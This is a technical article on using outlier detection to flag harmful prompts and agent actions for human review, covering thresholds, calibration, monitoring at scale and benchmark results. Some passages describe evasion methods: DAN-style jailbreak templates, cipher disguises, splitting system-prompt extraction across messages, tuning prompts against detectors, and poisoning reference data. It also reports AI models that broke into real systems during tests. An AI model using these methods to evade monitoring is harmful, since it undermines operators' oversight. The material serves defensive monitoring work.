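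Breunig and colleagues illustrate the effect of k, the number of neighbours used, with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. Members of the cluster of 10 are strong outliers when k is between 10 and 35. At k = 36, the neighbours of points in the cluster of 35 start to include some of these ten, and the two clusters begin to behave as one group of 45. From k = 45, the neighbours of points in this combined group include points from the cluster of 500, so all 45 become outliers. Scores in the cluster of 500 stay close to 1 throughout. Like Breunig and colleagues, the machine-learning toolkit Weka uses each point's maximum score over a range of k, which is 10 to 40 by default.

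Taking the maximum LOF score over a range of k helps a little in practice. On the 52 datasets of Bouman and colleagues, LOF had an average AUROC of 0.617 when they averaged its results over k from 5 to 29, and 0.643 when they used the highest score for k from 5 to 30.

An operator who uses only a sample of the reference set should also reconsider k. Keeping one prompt in ten reduces a group of 100 to about ten, so k = 20 on the sample is roughly equivalent to k = 200 on the full set.

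### Scoring against a reference set or within a batch

A program can compare each new prompt with a fixed reference set, or pool a day's prompts and compare them with each other. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,446 test datasets for outlier detection, supports both approaches. Its training data contain only normal points, so researchers can score test points against them or combine training and test data into one batch.

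With a fixed reference set, the program calculates the density of each reference point once and stores it. To score a new point, it finds the k nearest reference points and divides their average density by the new point's density. If the reference set is 0, 1, 2 and 3, a new point at 10 scores 5.0, just as before. It would still score 5.0 if a hundred others arrived at 10 on the same day, because new points are compared only with the reference set. Scoring all the points as one batch would make those at 10 look ordinary, because they would count as each other's neighbours.

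With a fixed reference set, a prompt can also be scored as soon as it arrives, and its score doesn't depend on what else came in that day. But the set goes out of date. When a service adds a feature, the first harmless requests for it will look strange until someone updates the set. The set also has to be free of misuse. Comparing items within a batch doesn't require a clean history, and it can turn up odd items in old logs, including misuse that nobody noticed at the time.

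If the program scores a reference point as if it were new, the point counts as its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0, and may look more ordinary than it is. The program therefore has to leave each reference point out of its own neighbourhood, particularly when the operator uses these scores to choose a threshold.

### Duplicates

Prompt traffic contains many exact copies, such as greetings, templates and automated test messages. If a point has at least k copies, its reachability distances to them are all 0 and its density is infinite. A slightly different message next to these copies then gets an infinite LOF, even if it is harmless. Software that adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero gives that message an enormous score instead. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different locations, so that a thousand copies of "hello" count as one neighbour.

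Duplicates cause the opposite problem for kNN, because a problem item with more than k copies has a distance of 0. This probably explains why kNN and LOF did worse than guessing on "http", a collection of web connections, in the 2024 journal version of the comparison by Bouman and colleagues, which kept duplicates. kNN had an AUROC of 0.15 and LOF 0.37, while an isolation forest's AUROC rounded to 1.00. The 2023 preprint had removed duplicates from every dataset, which reduced the number of anomalies in http from 2,211 to 72.

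It makes sense to remove duplicate prompts before scoring but keep a count of them. The score then shows how unusual the wording is, and the reviewer can still see, for example, that 3,000 accounts sent the same prompt.

### Finding neighbours at scale

Comparing a million new prompts with ten million reference prompts requires computing ten trillion distances. With 768-dimensional embeddings, that is about 7.7 quadrillion multiplications, which would take nearly nine days on a processor core that does ten billion a second. Graphics processors are far faster, so an exact search is feasible at this size, but the running time grows with both the traffic and the reference set. When a batch is scored against itself, the running time grows faster still, because doubling the batch quadruples the number of pairs. *Finding radio transients with anomaly detection and active learning* (2024) makes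 this point about LOF and contrasts it with isolation forests, whose running time only doubles when the data double.

*RIFT* (2026) notes that kNN scores can take a lot of computation in high dimensions without approximate indexing. An approximate index divides the reference points into cells, or links each point to some of its neighbours, so that a search covers only the parts most likely to contain the nearest neighbours. This is much faster than an exact search but sometimes misses a true neighbour.

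With kNN distance, these misses can make a score too high but never too low, because a search that overlooks a close neighbour has to use a more distant one. Every prompt whose true score exceeds the threshold is therefore still flagged. The operator can recalculate exact distances for the flagged prompts alone and drop the ones that were flagged by mistake. For 500 prompts, that takes five billion distance calculations instead of ten trillion.

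LOF has no such guarantee. Missing a neighbour can make a point's own density too low, which raises its score, but it can also make its neighbours' densities too low, which lowers the score. Calculating the reference densities with an exact search removes part of the second problem. Other methods avoid searching for neighbours. For example, *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) describes how to find local and global outliers in time proportional to the number of points.

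### Which detectors do best

The journal version of the study by Bouman and colleagues compares 33 detectors, one more than the preprint, and classes about a third of its tabular datasets as local problems, up from a quarter in the preprint. To imitate an operator without labels, they averaged each detector's AUROC over a range of reasonable settings instead of tuning them.

| Detector | All datasets | Local | Global |
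|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, average distance | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.755 |
| kNN, k-th distance | 0.745 | 0.722 | 0.770 |
| LOF | 0.617 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| LOF, highest value over a range of k | 0.643 | 0.708 | 0.615 |
| KDE | 0.743 | 0.693 | 0.782 |
| Mahalanobis distance, robust version | 0.762 | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| Isolation forest | 0.759 | 0.637 | 0.837 |
| Extended isolation forest (slanted cuts) | 0.770 | 0.646 | 0.849 |

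Average kNN distance did best on local problems and extended isolation forests did best on global ones. Bouman and colleagues conclude that these two detectors are enough for most data of this kind. The overall ranking is less certain, because when the type of anomaly is unknown, they recommended the k-th neighbour distance in the preprint but the extended isolation forest in the journal version.

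Surprisingly, LOF did worse than plain kNN on local problems, the task it was designed for. Bouman and colleagues suggest that LOF suffers when anomalies are common enough to hide one another, but this can explain at most part of the result. Anomalies make up more than 30% of the points in nine of their datasets, far more than expected among prompts. Yet LOF also did badly on the "smtp" dataset, where only 30 of 95,156 points are anomalies, scoring 0.48 against 0.91 for kNN. On "pen-local", with ten anomalies among 6,723 points, both scored 0.98.

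Bouman and colleagues sorted the datasets into "local" and "global" by which detectors did well on them, so LOF was bound to look better on the local ones. Studies that create local anomalies avoid this circularity, though artificial anomalies may not resemble real ones. Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues (2025) report in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that in ADBench, a widely used collection of 57 datasets, LOF beat the other detectors on local anomalies and kNN came first on global ones. *The weird and the wonderful in our Solar System* (2024) tested detectors on artificial anomalies in astronomical data. kNN did best on global anomalies and isolation forests on clustered ones, but several methods, including kNN and LOF, were about equal on local ones.

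Röchner and colleagues doubt that average rankings of detectors mean much. They built a deliberately crude detector that counts how many of a point's features fall in the top or bottom 5% of the training data. It ranked second of five on ADBench, ahead of two neural networks, though it did not differ significantly from any of the other four. But it can't find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because none of the anomaly's features is extreme.

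Ding and colleagues argue that kNN does well on ADBench because most of the benchmark's anomalies are global and resemble random noise added to every feature, which is the kind of anomaly a plain distance detects. One version of DTE, the detector that beat kNN, ranks points in the same order as their average squared distance to their k nearest neighbours. Nearly half the ADBench datasets also have fewer than 20 features, while text embeddings have hundreds.

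The ranking changes on text. Isolation forests did poorly in Xiao and Fan's benchmark, so the tabular results are not a good reason to choose one for prompts. They may do poorly because an embedding spreads meaning over hundreds of dimensions, so splitting on one dimension does little to separate unusual prompts from ordinary ones. For prompts, kNN distance is a sensible starting point, and LOF is worth adding where some groups of prompts are much tighter than others.

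## Setting the threshold and running the review

An outlier score ranks the traffic from most to least unusual. The operator then has to decide how far down the ranking reviewers should read, which depends mainly on how rare misuse is and how many reviewers are available.

### The arithmetic of rare events

In the earlier example, a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful. If its detector catches 80% of the harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 80 harmful prompts and 9,999 harmless ones, so precision is 80 out of 10,079, or 0.8%.

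To fit the daily queue of 500, the operator raises the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.05%. This also reduces the number of harmful prompts that exceed it. If 20% of them still do, the detector flags about 520 prompts a day, 20 of them harmful. Precision has risen to 3.8%, but the detector now misses 80 of the day's 100 harmful prompts.

In general, if π is the share of traffic that is harmful, d the share of harmful items that the detector catches and f the false positive rate,

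precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, f affects precision far more than d does. Catching all 100 harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1% would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did the same calculation for break-ins on a small computer network. He assumed a million log records a day and two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But at 100 false alarms a day, at most 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention long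 before that.

He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. By that standard, most reviewers would lose faith in a queue that is 96% false. The standard may be too strict for reviewers, though, because a plant alarm interrupts someone doing another job, while a reviewer's job is to read the queue.

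Reviewers can get better odds by waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm, which is costly, or ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. A prompt service could wait until the same account has triggered two flags. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, and the detector flags 80% of misusers' prompts and 1% of everyone else's. An account whose first prompt is flagged has a 0.8% chance of belonging to a misuser. If its second prompt is also flagged, the chance rises to 39%.

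That calculation is correct only if the two flags are independent, and often they won't be. A Swahili speaker's second prompt is unusual for the same reason as the first. Waiting for a second flag also lets the first harmful request through without review.

### Choosing the threshold by counting

The simplest policy is to read the 500 highest-scoring items each day, with no threshold. This keeps the workload constant, but reviewers don't read fewer items on a quiet day or more on the day of an attack. With a fixed threshold, the length of the queue varies, and a sudden change is informative.

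A raw score is a poor basis for a threshold, because an LOF of 3.2 doesn't tell the operator how many harmless prompts score that high. The operator can find out by setting aside n past prompts that aren't in the reference set and scoring them against it. These prompts form the calibration set. A new prompt then gets a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

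If 4 of 9,999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new prompt, its p-value is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. An operator who flags every prompt with a p-value of 0.0005 or less will flag at most 0.05% of harmless prompts on average. This is because a new prompt from the same kind of traffic as the 9,999 others is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 10,000, so it has 5 chances in 10,000 of landing in the top five. This limit holds for any outlier score, although a bad score will catch few problems.

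The calibration set has to be large enough for the threshold. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so with 1,000 calibration prompts no prompt could reach 0.0005. Even 9,999 may be too few, because the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that an operator with an unlucky set can get far more false alarms than intended, every day. In our example, the threshold depends on just five high-scoring prompts. For nine calibration sets in ten, the true false positive rate would lie between about 0.02% and 0.09%, or 200 to 900 false alarms a day. With a million calibration prompts, the range narrows to between 460 and 540. Bates and colleagues also give an adjusted p-value that holds with a chosen level of confidence for the operator's particular set, but it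 catches fewer outliers.

Operators may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are false alarms. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts all m new items by p-value from smallest to largest and flags the first k items. Here q is the chosen limit, and k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m. The p-values all depend on the same calibration set, which could have invalidated the procedure, but Bates and colleagues proved that it still works on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how this dependence arises and why existing methods can handle it.

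The procedure needs a lot of calibration data. With a million prompts and a limit of 50%, flagging 100 of them requires the hundredth-smallest p-value to be at most 0.00005. With 9,999 calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, so the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 200 prompts tied at that value.

A false discovery is a flagged item that comes from the same distribution as the calibration traffic. On a service that has never received prompts in Swahili, a cooking question in Swahili is a true discovery because it differs from that traffic, even though it is harmless. A false discovery rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of the flagged prompts are harmful.

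### When the traffic changes

This approach assumes that new harmless traffic is similar to the calibration traffic, but a product launch can change the traffic overnight. Suppose a service adds a spreadsheet tool and 2% of the next day's million prompts are about it. If a tenth of those 20,000 prompts exceed the threshold, reviewers receive 2,000 extra flags, four times what they can review in a day, mixed in with the flags for real problems.

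Before the launch, the operator can add prompts from staff and early testers to the reference set. A small number may be enough, since adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations removed most of the false alarms in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. The calibration set also needs examples of the new traffic, in realistic proportions. Calibrating on full weeks of past traffic keeps ordinary weekend traffic from looking like a change. Some operators may want separate thresholds for subgroups such as languages.

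Slower drift is harder to notice, but plotting how many prompts fall below the p-value threshold each day can help reveal it. The number should stay near 500. If it rises to 800 over two months, the calibration set is probably out of date. If it falls, recent additions to the reference set may have made too much traffic look ordinary.

Fisher's method, a common way to combine many p-values into one, is not a reliable test of whether a day's traffic contains any outliers, so it can't replace the plot. It gives far too many false alarms here because the p-values share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time when there are three times as many new items as calibration items. By their formula, the rate is about 43% when there are a hundred times as many, which is roughly the ratio of a million prompts to 9,999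 calibration items.

Frequent updates to the reference set can let an attacker train the system to treat his activity as ordinary, which Axelsson lists among the weaknesses of anomaly detection. Operators can make this harder by waiting a few weeks before adding new traffic, so that complaints and bans have time to arrive, and by limiting how many near-copies any one account can contribute.

### Misuse already in the history

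Past traffic always contains some misuse, which can affect the threshold if it enters the calibration set and the scores if it enters the reference set.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) examines how contamination affects conformal thresholds. Outliers in the calibration set usually have high scores, so they push the threshold up. The detector then raises fewer false alarms than intended but also catches fewer real outliers. The table gives averages over six tests on images, with 5% outliers in the calibration set and a target false positive rate of 1%.

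| Treatment of the calibration set | Actual false positive rate | Outliers caught, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove every outlier (impossible in practice) | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Delete the highest-scoring 5% without reading them | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Read the 50 highest-scoring items and delete only the real outliers | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Read 50 random items and use only the normal ones | 0% | 0 |

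Deleting high-scoring items without reading them more than triples the intended false positive rate, although it looks best in the last column. The rate rises because this also deletes the strangest harmless items, so the next strange but harmless item looks more extreme than it should. A clean random sample of 50 scores is too small to flag anything, because no p-value can fall below about 0.02 and a flag requires 0.01 or less.

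Reading the highest-scoring items and deleting only confirmed outliers is the sensible choice, and it is practical. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the number of items read is at most the target rate multiplied by n + 1, where n is the number of calibration prompts. For a million calibration prompts and a target rate of 0.05%, the limit is 500 items, or one day's reading.

Harmful prompts in the calibration set barely affect the threshold when misuse is as rare as in our example. A million calibration prompts would contain about 100 harmful ones, of which about 20 would score above the threshold. Removing the harmful prompts would change the false positive rate from 0.048% to 0.05%. Harmful prompts in the reference set can do much more damage, because old copies of a scam make a new one look ordinary.

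Reviewers won't find these old copies by reading the highest scorers, because the copies have low scores. Working backwards from known cases should help. Whenever reviewers confirm a problem, a program can search the reference set for near-copies and remove those that are also harmful. The operator can also remove everything that banned accounts sent, though much of it was probably harmless.

### What the reviewer sees

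Many of a day's 520 flags are likely to be near-copies. If a program groups them into, say, 150 clusters and shows each as one entry with a count of prompts and accounts, the reviewers have much less to read. They should still open several prompts in a large cluster, because one altered refund request can be grouped with fifty harmless ones.

Some groups of flagged items come back every week. *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning* (2020) describes a network-security system that drops a new alert if it is similar enough to past alerts that an analyst judged to be false. Otherwise, the analyst sees the alert with the log entries behind it. This saves work, but an attacker who learns which alerts the analysts have dismissed can try to imitate one. Moving such items down the queue and having someone read a few each week is safer than dropping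 them.

Each entry should also show the flagged item's nearest neighbours in the reference set, so that the reviewer can see how it differs. The altered refund request would appear beside three requests that follow the same template but name the sender's own account, which makes the problem obvious. The display helps less with global outliers. A prompt in a home-made cipher has nothing in common with its neighbours, so they show only that it is strange.

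### A language model as second reader

A language model can read far more than people can, so the operator can choose a looser threshold if a model screens the flags first. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 10,079 prompts, of which 80 are harmful. If a model reads all of them and passes on 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, the human reviewers receive 572 prompts, of which 72 are harmful. That is 3.6 times as many harmful prompts as they received with the strict threshold, for about 10% more reading. These rates are also made up, but they show why a two-stage process is attractive.

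Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such a process. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company monitors a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then condenses hundreds of those summaries into a report on one user's activity, with an estimate of harm and citations to particular interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report looks worrying, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The random sample matters because, when a report misinterprets a user's activity, the prompts it cites will tend to fit the mistake.

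Reviewers who work from reports on whole accounts can catch misuse that no single prompt reveals. For example, one request to click a button could be a software test, but thousands could be a scheme to defraud advertisers. The model is also instructed to report obvious harm that isn't on its list, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Sumers and colleagues also measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings for whole accounts but don't give the figures, so it isn't clear how many harmful users the system missed.

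Anthropic has also used a model as second reader when searching old records. In 2026, after its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The first stage used known signs rather than a density score, but having a model review the flagged transcripts would work with either.

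A model can miss problems that nobody has described to it, as the judge in the study by Zhong and colleagues did, so an operator who lets it discard flags may lose the novel cases that density scores are meant to find. As a precaution, people can read a random sample of the discarded flags and the few items with the highest outlier scores, whether or not the model discarded them. Attackers can also write prompts to mislead the model, which is why Anthropic doesn't publish the exact instructions it gives its summariser.

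### Learning from the verdicts

Every verdict is a labelled example that operators can use to improve the ranking. *Anomaly Detection in a Large-scale Cloud Platform* (2020) describes a detector for IBM's cloud service that sends alerts to engineers in a chat channel. The engineers can choose from four answers: an anomaly that affects a client, an anomaly with no impact, not an anomaly, and "I am not sure".

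A prompt service would benefit from copying the distinction between the second and third answers, because they call for different fixes. If a prompt is unusual but harmless, the detector worked correctly, and the operator can add the prompt to the reference set. If the prompt isn't unusual, the embedding or the score is probably at fault, and adding one prompt won't fix that.

Active anomaly discovery changes the detector after each verdict. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) summarises the original method, which Das and colleagues introduced in 2016. The method combines several detectors in a weighted sum and recalculates the weights each time so that the ranking agrees as well as possible with all the verdicts so far.

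Suppose an operator scores agent actions in two ways, one for unusual text and one for unusual destinations, and gives each a weight of 0.5. A harmless action in Swahili scores 10 for text and 2 for destination, for a total of 6.0. An upload of customer data scores 4 and 7, for a total of 5.5, so it ranks lower. After a reviewer clears the Swahili action and confirms the upload, the program might change the weights to 0.3 and 0.7. The totals become 4.4 and 6.1, and similar uploads will now rank above similar Swahili actions.

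Several studies report that this kind of feedback works. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) found that an isolation forest performed significantly better with yes-or-no verdicts than without them. *Improve black-box sequential anomaly detector relevancy with limited user feedback* (2020) reports that a small number of verdicts improved precision and recall for a range of detectors. Astronomers also use the method. *SNAD* (2026) describes a project whose free software includes active anomaly discovery and a newer, related method called PineForest. The aim is for a large share of the outliers an expert looks at to be scientifically interesting rather than merely odd.

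None of these studies used prompts or agent actions. In security work, the weights are likely to move towards kinds of misuse that reviewers already know, because reviewers can only confirm what they see and recognise. After enough rounds, the detector would behave like a classifier and lose its advantage on misuse that nobody has described. An operator can limit this by ranking most of the queue with the adjusted score and reserving a fixed share, perhaps a fifth, for cases ranked by the original score.

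### Fatigue, privacy and mistakes

Reviewing 520 flags at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, or a day's work for two or three people. If three reviewers split the flags, each sees about 166 harmless items and seven real problems a day, so their attention will probably lapse at times.

Evidence from a related task is discouraging. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic says that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and it later added operating-system-level protection. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them. The users were also programmers trying to finish their own work, not trained reviewers. Still, a check that nearly always ends in approval gives little protection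 unless somebody tests whether reviewers catch the exceptions.

Review also means that strangers read people's conversations. Microsoft lets only authorised employees read flagged prompts from its Azure OpenAI service, and they need a team manager's approval and a secured workstation. For services hosted in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are located there too. Some customers are allowed to opt out of human review, so Microsoft has to rely on automated checks for their traffic. Anthropic applies the same access rules to summaries as to the original conversations, which makes sense because a good summary can reveal the same private information.

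The decisions that follow can be wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. These bans cover every kind of violation and every method of detection. There were about 63,000 a day, presumably too many for people to read each case closely. The successful appeals are a lower limit on the number of mistakes, since many people who lose an account never appeal. They are still valuable data for a density detector, because each one identifies a harmless user who looked suspicious.

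Human review is also a bottleneck when a company monitors its own agents. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents. Some high-risk training environments were still paused until someone could review them manually.

### Estimating what the queue misses

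Precision is easy to measure because reviewers read every flagged item, but the number of missed problems is much harder to estimate because nobody reads the other 999,480 prompts.

Reviewers can check for missed harmful prompts by reading a random sample of the unflagged prompts. Suppose they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful. If a fraction r of the unflagged traffic is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^3000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%. The sample therefore rules out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But 0.1% of a million prompts is 1,000, ten times the number of harmful prompts in our example, so reviewers could easily find nothing harmful in the sample even if the detector caught almost none of them.

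In the example, 80 harmful prompts went unflagged, or about 1 in 12,500 unflagged prompts. A sample of 3,000 would have a 79% chance of containing none. To show that fewer than 100 in a million were harmful, the reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged prompts without finding a harmful one, which would take sixty days if they did nothing else. Sumers and colleagues call human review of unflagged traffic impractical at the scale of modern services and also raise privacy concerns.

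An audit finds far more missed harmful prompts if it samples more heavily just below the threshold. When the operator lowered the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05%, the detector stopped flagging 9,559 prompts, of which 60 were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 of those would take two days to read and contain about six harmful prompts. Multiplying six by 9.559 gives an estimate of 57, close to the actual 60. This works only because the detector ranks those prompts fairly high. The other 20 harmful prompts are spread among nearly a million that look ordinary, too few for a sample of practical size to find.

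Operators can use planted test cases to estimate what share of harmful activity the detector catches. The operator writes or collects known harmful prompts, sends them through the service from test accounts and counts how many the detector flags. For agents, a test could be a staged session in which an agent uploads a made-up customer list. If the detector flags 40 of 200 planted prompts, it catches 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 26%. If reviewers also confirmed 20 real problems in one day, dividing 20 by 0.2 suggests there were about 100 real attempts that day.

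That estimate assumes that the planted prompts resemble real misuse. Testers tend to write obvious misuse, such as ciphers and blunt requests for malware, which a density score finds more easily than a request for a fake bank notice. Including misuse that looks ordinary makes the estimate more accurate. The planted prompts also need to differ from one another, because similar prompts will count as each other's neighbours if the operator scores them as one batch. The operator also has to keep them out of the reference set afterwards.

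Planted cases test the reviewers as well as the detector. If the detector flags 40 of 200 planted cases and the reviewers recognise only 32 of those, the whole process catches 16%, not 20%. Telling reviewers that the queue contains tests may also help them stay alert, since they will see realistic problems more often.

An audit can also fail because it leaves out part of the traffic. Before its larger search in 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it believed involved internet access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this scan found three incidents but missed a separate batch of affected transcripts. Sampling from the 141,000 could not have revealed the missing batch.

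Sometimes the detector isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A daily test on those platforms, using a prompt the classifiers were known to block, would have exposed the fault on the first day.

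## What has been caught among prompts

Density scores reliably pick out prompts that look strange as a whole, such as off-topic text, garbled or encoded strings, and well-known jailbreak templates. They are much less consistent at catching harmful requests in plain language, which differ from ordinary requests only in what they ask for.

### Prompts that stand out

A change of subject is the easiest difference to detect. When Ganguly and colleagues treated maths problems as normal and texts about philosophy, literature and cooking as anomalies, nearly every method they tried had an excellent AUROC, including some that failed on harmful prompts. An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so a recipe has no close neighbours among algebra problems. The operator of an AI maths tutor could flag requests for malware this way, but would also flag harmless requests for recipes. On a general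 assistant, few subjects are rare enough for this to help.

Disguising a request to get past a word filter also makes it stand out from ordinary traffic. Attackers may alter the request's letters, put it into a cipher or wrap it in computer code. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 272 papers on prompt security, explain that these disguises exploit a language model's ability to decode text that a simple filter can't.

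Some of these easily caught attacks would have failed anyway. Hong and colleagues compared how models answered harmful requests before and after an attack had rewritten the requests. On five open models, 20.3% of the requests got a harmful answer in their plain form but not after rewriting, sometimes because the model couldn't understand the new version. On six hosted models, including versions of GPT and Claude, the figure was 4.2%.

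Many hand-written jailbreaks circulate as templates. The best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), is a long text that tells the model to play a character without rules, followed by the user's request. The template is usually much longer than the request, so it largely determines the prompt's embedding, and few ordinary prompts resemble it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grant in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that even simple embedding distances can detect such prompts almost perfectly. A density score adds least for these prompts, though, because an operator with a copy of a template can search for it directly.

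Zhang and colleagues report that when an attacker tunes a prompt against a particular detector, measurements from a single layer of the model no longer separate that prompt from harmless ones. Attackers can also split a request across several messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an assistant's hidden instructions. "Print your full system prompt" makes the aim obvious, but a question about guidelines followed by a request for the precise wording looks like an ordinary conversation. The paper's detector links similar messages within a session and uses a trained classifier to judge the pattern.

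### How Trust The Typical works

Trust The Typical (T3), built by Ganguly and colleagues, combines several neighbourhood measures instead of using one distance. It embeds each prompt with three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and takes four measures with each.

Two of the measures can be pictured by drawing a circle around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. They depend on which of these circles contain the new prompt. The other two use a circle around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the same test batch, and they depend on which reference prompts fall inside it. The table shows what to expect for an ordinary prompt if k is 5 and the reference set and the batch each contain 1,000 prompts.

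| Measure | Name in the paper | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any reference prompt's circle contains the new prompt | Precision | Nearly always yes |
| How many reference prompts' circles contain it | Density | 5 on average |
| How many reference prompts fall inside its own circle | Recall | 5 on average |
| Whether any reference prompt falls inside its own circle | Coverage | Nearly always yes |

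(The paper divides the two counts by constants, which doesn't affect the comparison. Its "precision" is unrelated to the precision of a review queue.)

T3 computes 12 numbers for each prompt by applying four measures with each of three encoders. It then fits a density model to the numbers from roughly 40,000 safe prompts, which come from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. One version uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, and the other a one-class SVM. A prompt gets a high outlier score if its combination of numbers is rare among safe prompts.

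The system is fast enough to run while a model generates text. Ganguly and colleagues checked the output about every 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. Their test used a very small, fast language model, which left little time for the checks to run in the background.

### What T3 caught

The table gives results for five of the test sets. Where T3 has two values, they come from its two versions. The last two columns show results for plain kNN distance and Mahalanobis distance, which Ganguly and colleagues tested in an appendix.

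| Harmful texts | T3, AUROC | T3, published error rate | kNN, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 0.99 | 2–3% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76–0.86 | 45–54% | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| BeaverTails | 0.61–0.73 | 78–88% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

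The published error rate is probably mislabelled. The paper defines it as the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the harmful ones. The numbers fit the reverse definition, the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold lets 95% of the safe ones through. In a smaller test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, for example, the published rate is 4.35%, which matches two of the 46 attacks but no whole number of the safe prompts. All the rates for HarmBench are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if they were measured on 200 harmful prompts rather than on the 15,000 safe prompts in the test set. Researchers who detect outliers in images often use this reverse definition, and T3 adapts a method for images.

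If the reverse definition is right, T3 catches 84% of AdvBench's requests at a false positive rate of 5%. On a service with a million prompts a day, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms, a hundred times what the reviewers in our example can read. Under the paper's own definition, T3 would catch 95% of the requests and raise about 158,000 false alarms. Neither result shows how many harmful prompts T3 would catch at a false positive rate of 0.05%, the highest the reviewers could handle.

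The older outlier methods did far worse. The paper mentions ten but reports results for nine. If its error rates are miss rates, all nine missed at least 95% of the OffensEval posts and 97% of the AdvBench requests, while flagging 5% of prompts at random would miss 95%. The comparison may be unfair to the older methods, because most were designed for images and several needed a stand-in for the trained classifier they normally use.

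kNN needed no such adaptation, so the same explanation doesn't apply to it. On OffensEval, its AUROC was a respectable 0.80, but it caught only 10% of the offensive posts at a false positive rate of 5%. On AdvBench, it caught none, and its AUROC of 0.42 was worse than guessing, probably because AdvBench's requests are short and direct, like many everyday instructions, while the safe prompts include some long and peculiar ones.

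Mahalanobis distance was no more reliable. It did well in the paper's opening illustration, but its AUROC was only 0.62–0.73 on the six toxicity test sets.

T3 also depends on the choice of encoder. With larger encoders, its published error rate on OffensEval rose from 2–3% to 28–41%.

### The effect of the test batch

T3 and kNN both use nearest neighbours, but on AdvBench T3's AUROC was at least 0.96 and kNN's was 0.42. The difference may be partly due to the two T3 measures that depend on the other prompts in the batch. A benchmark supplies hundreds or thousands of harmful prompts at once, and they are often similar. The circle around each one only has to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour in the batch, which is probably another harmful prompt close by, so the circle is small. Few or no reference prompts fall inside it, which makes the prompt look unusual.

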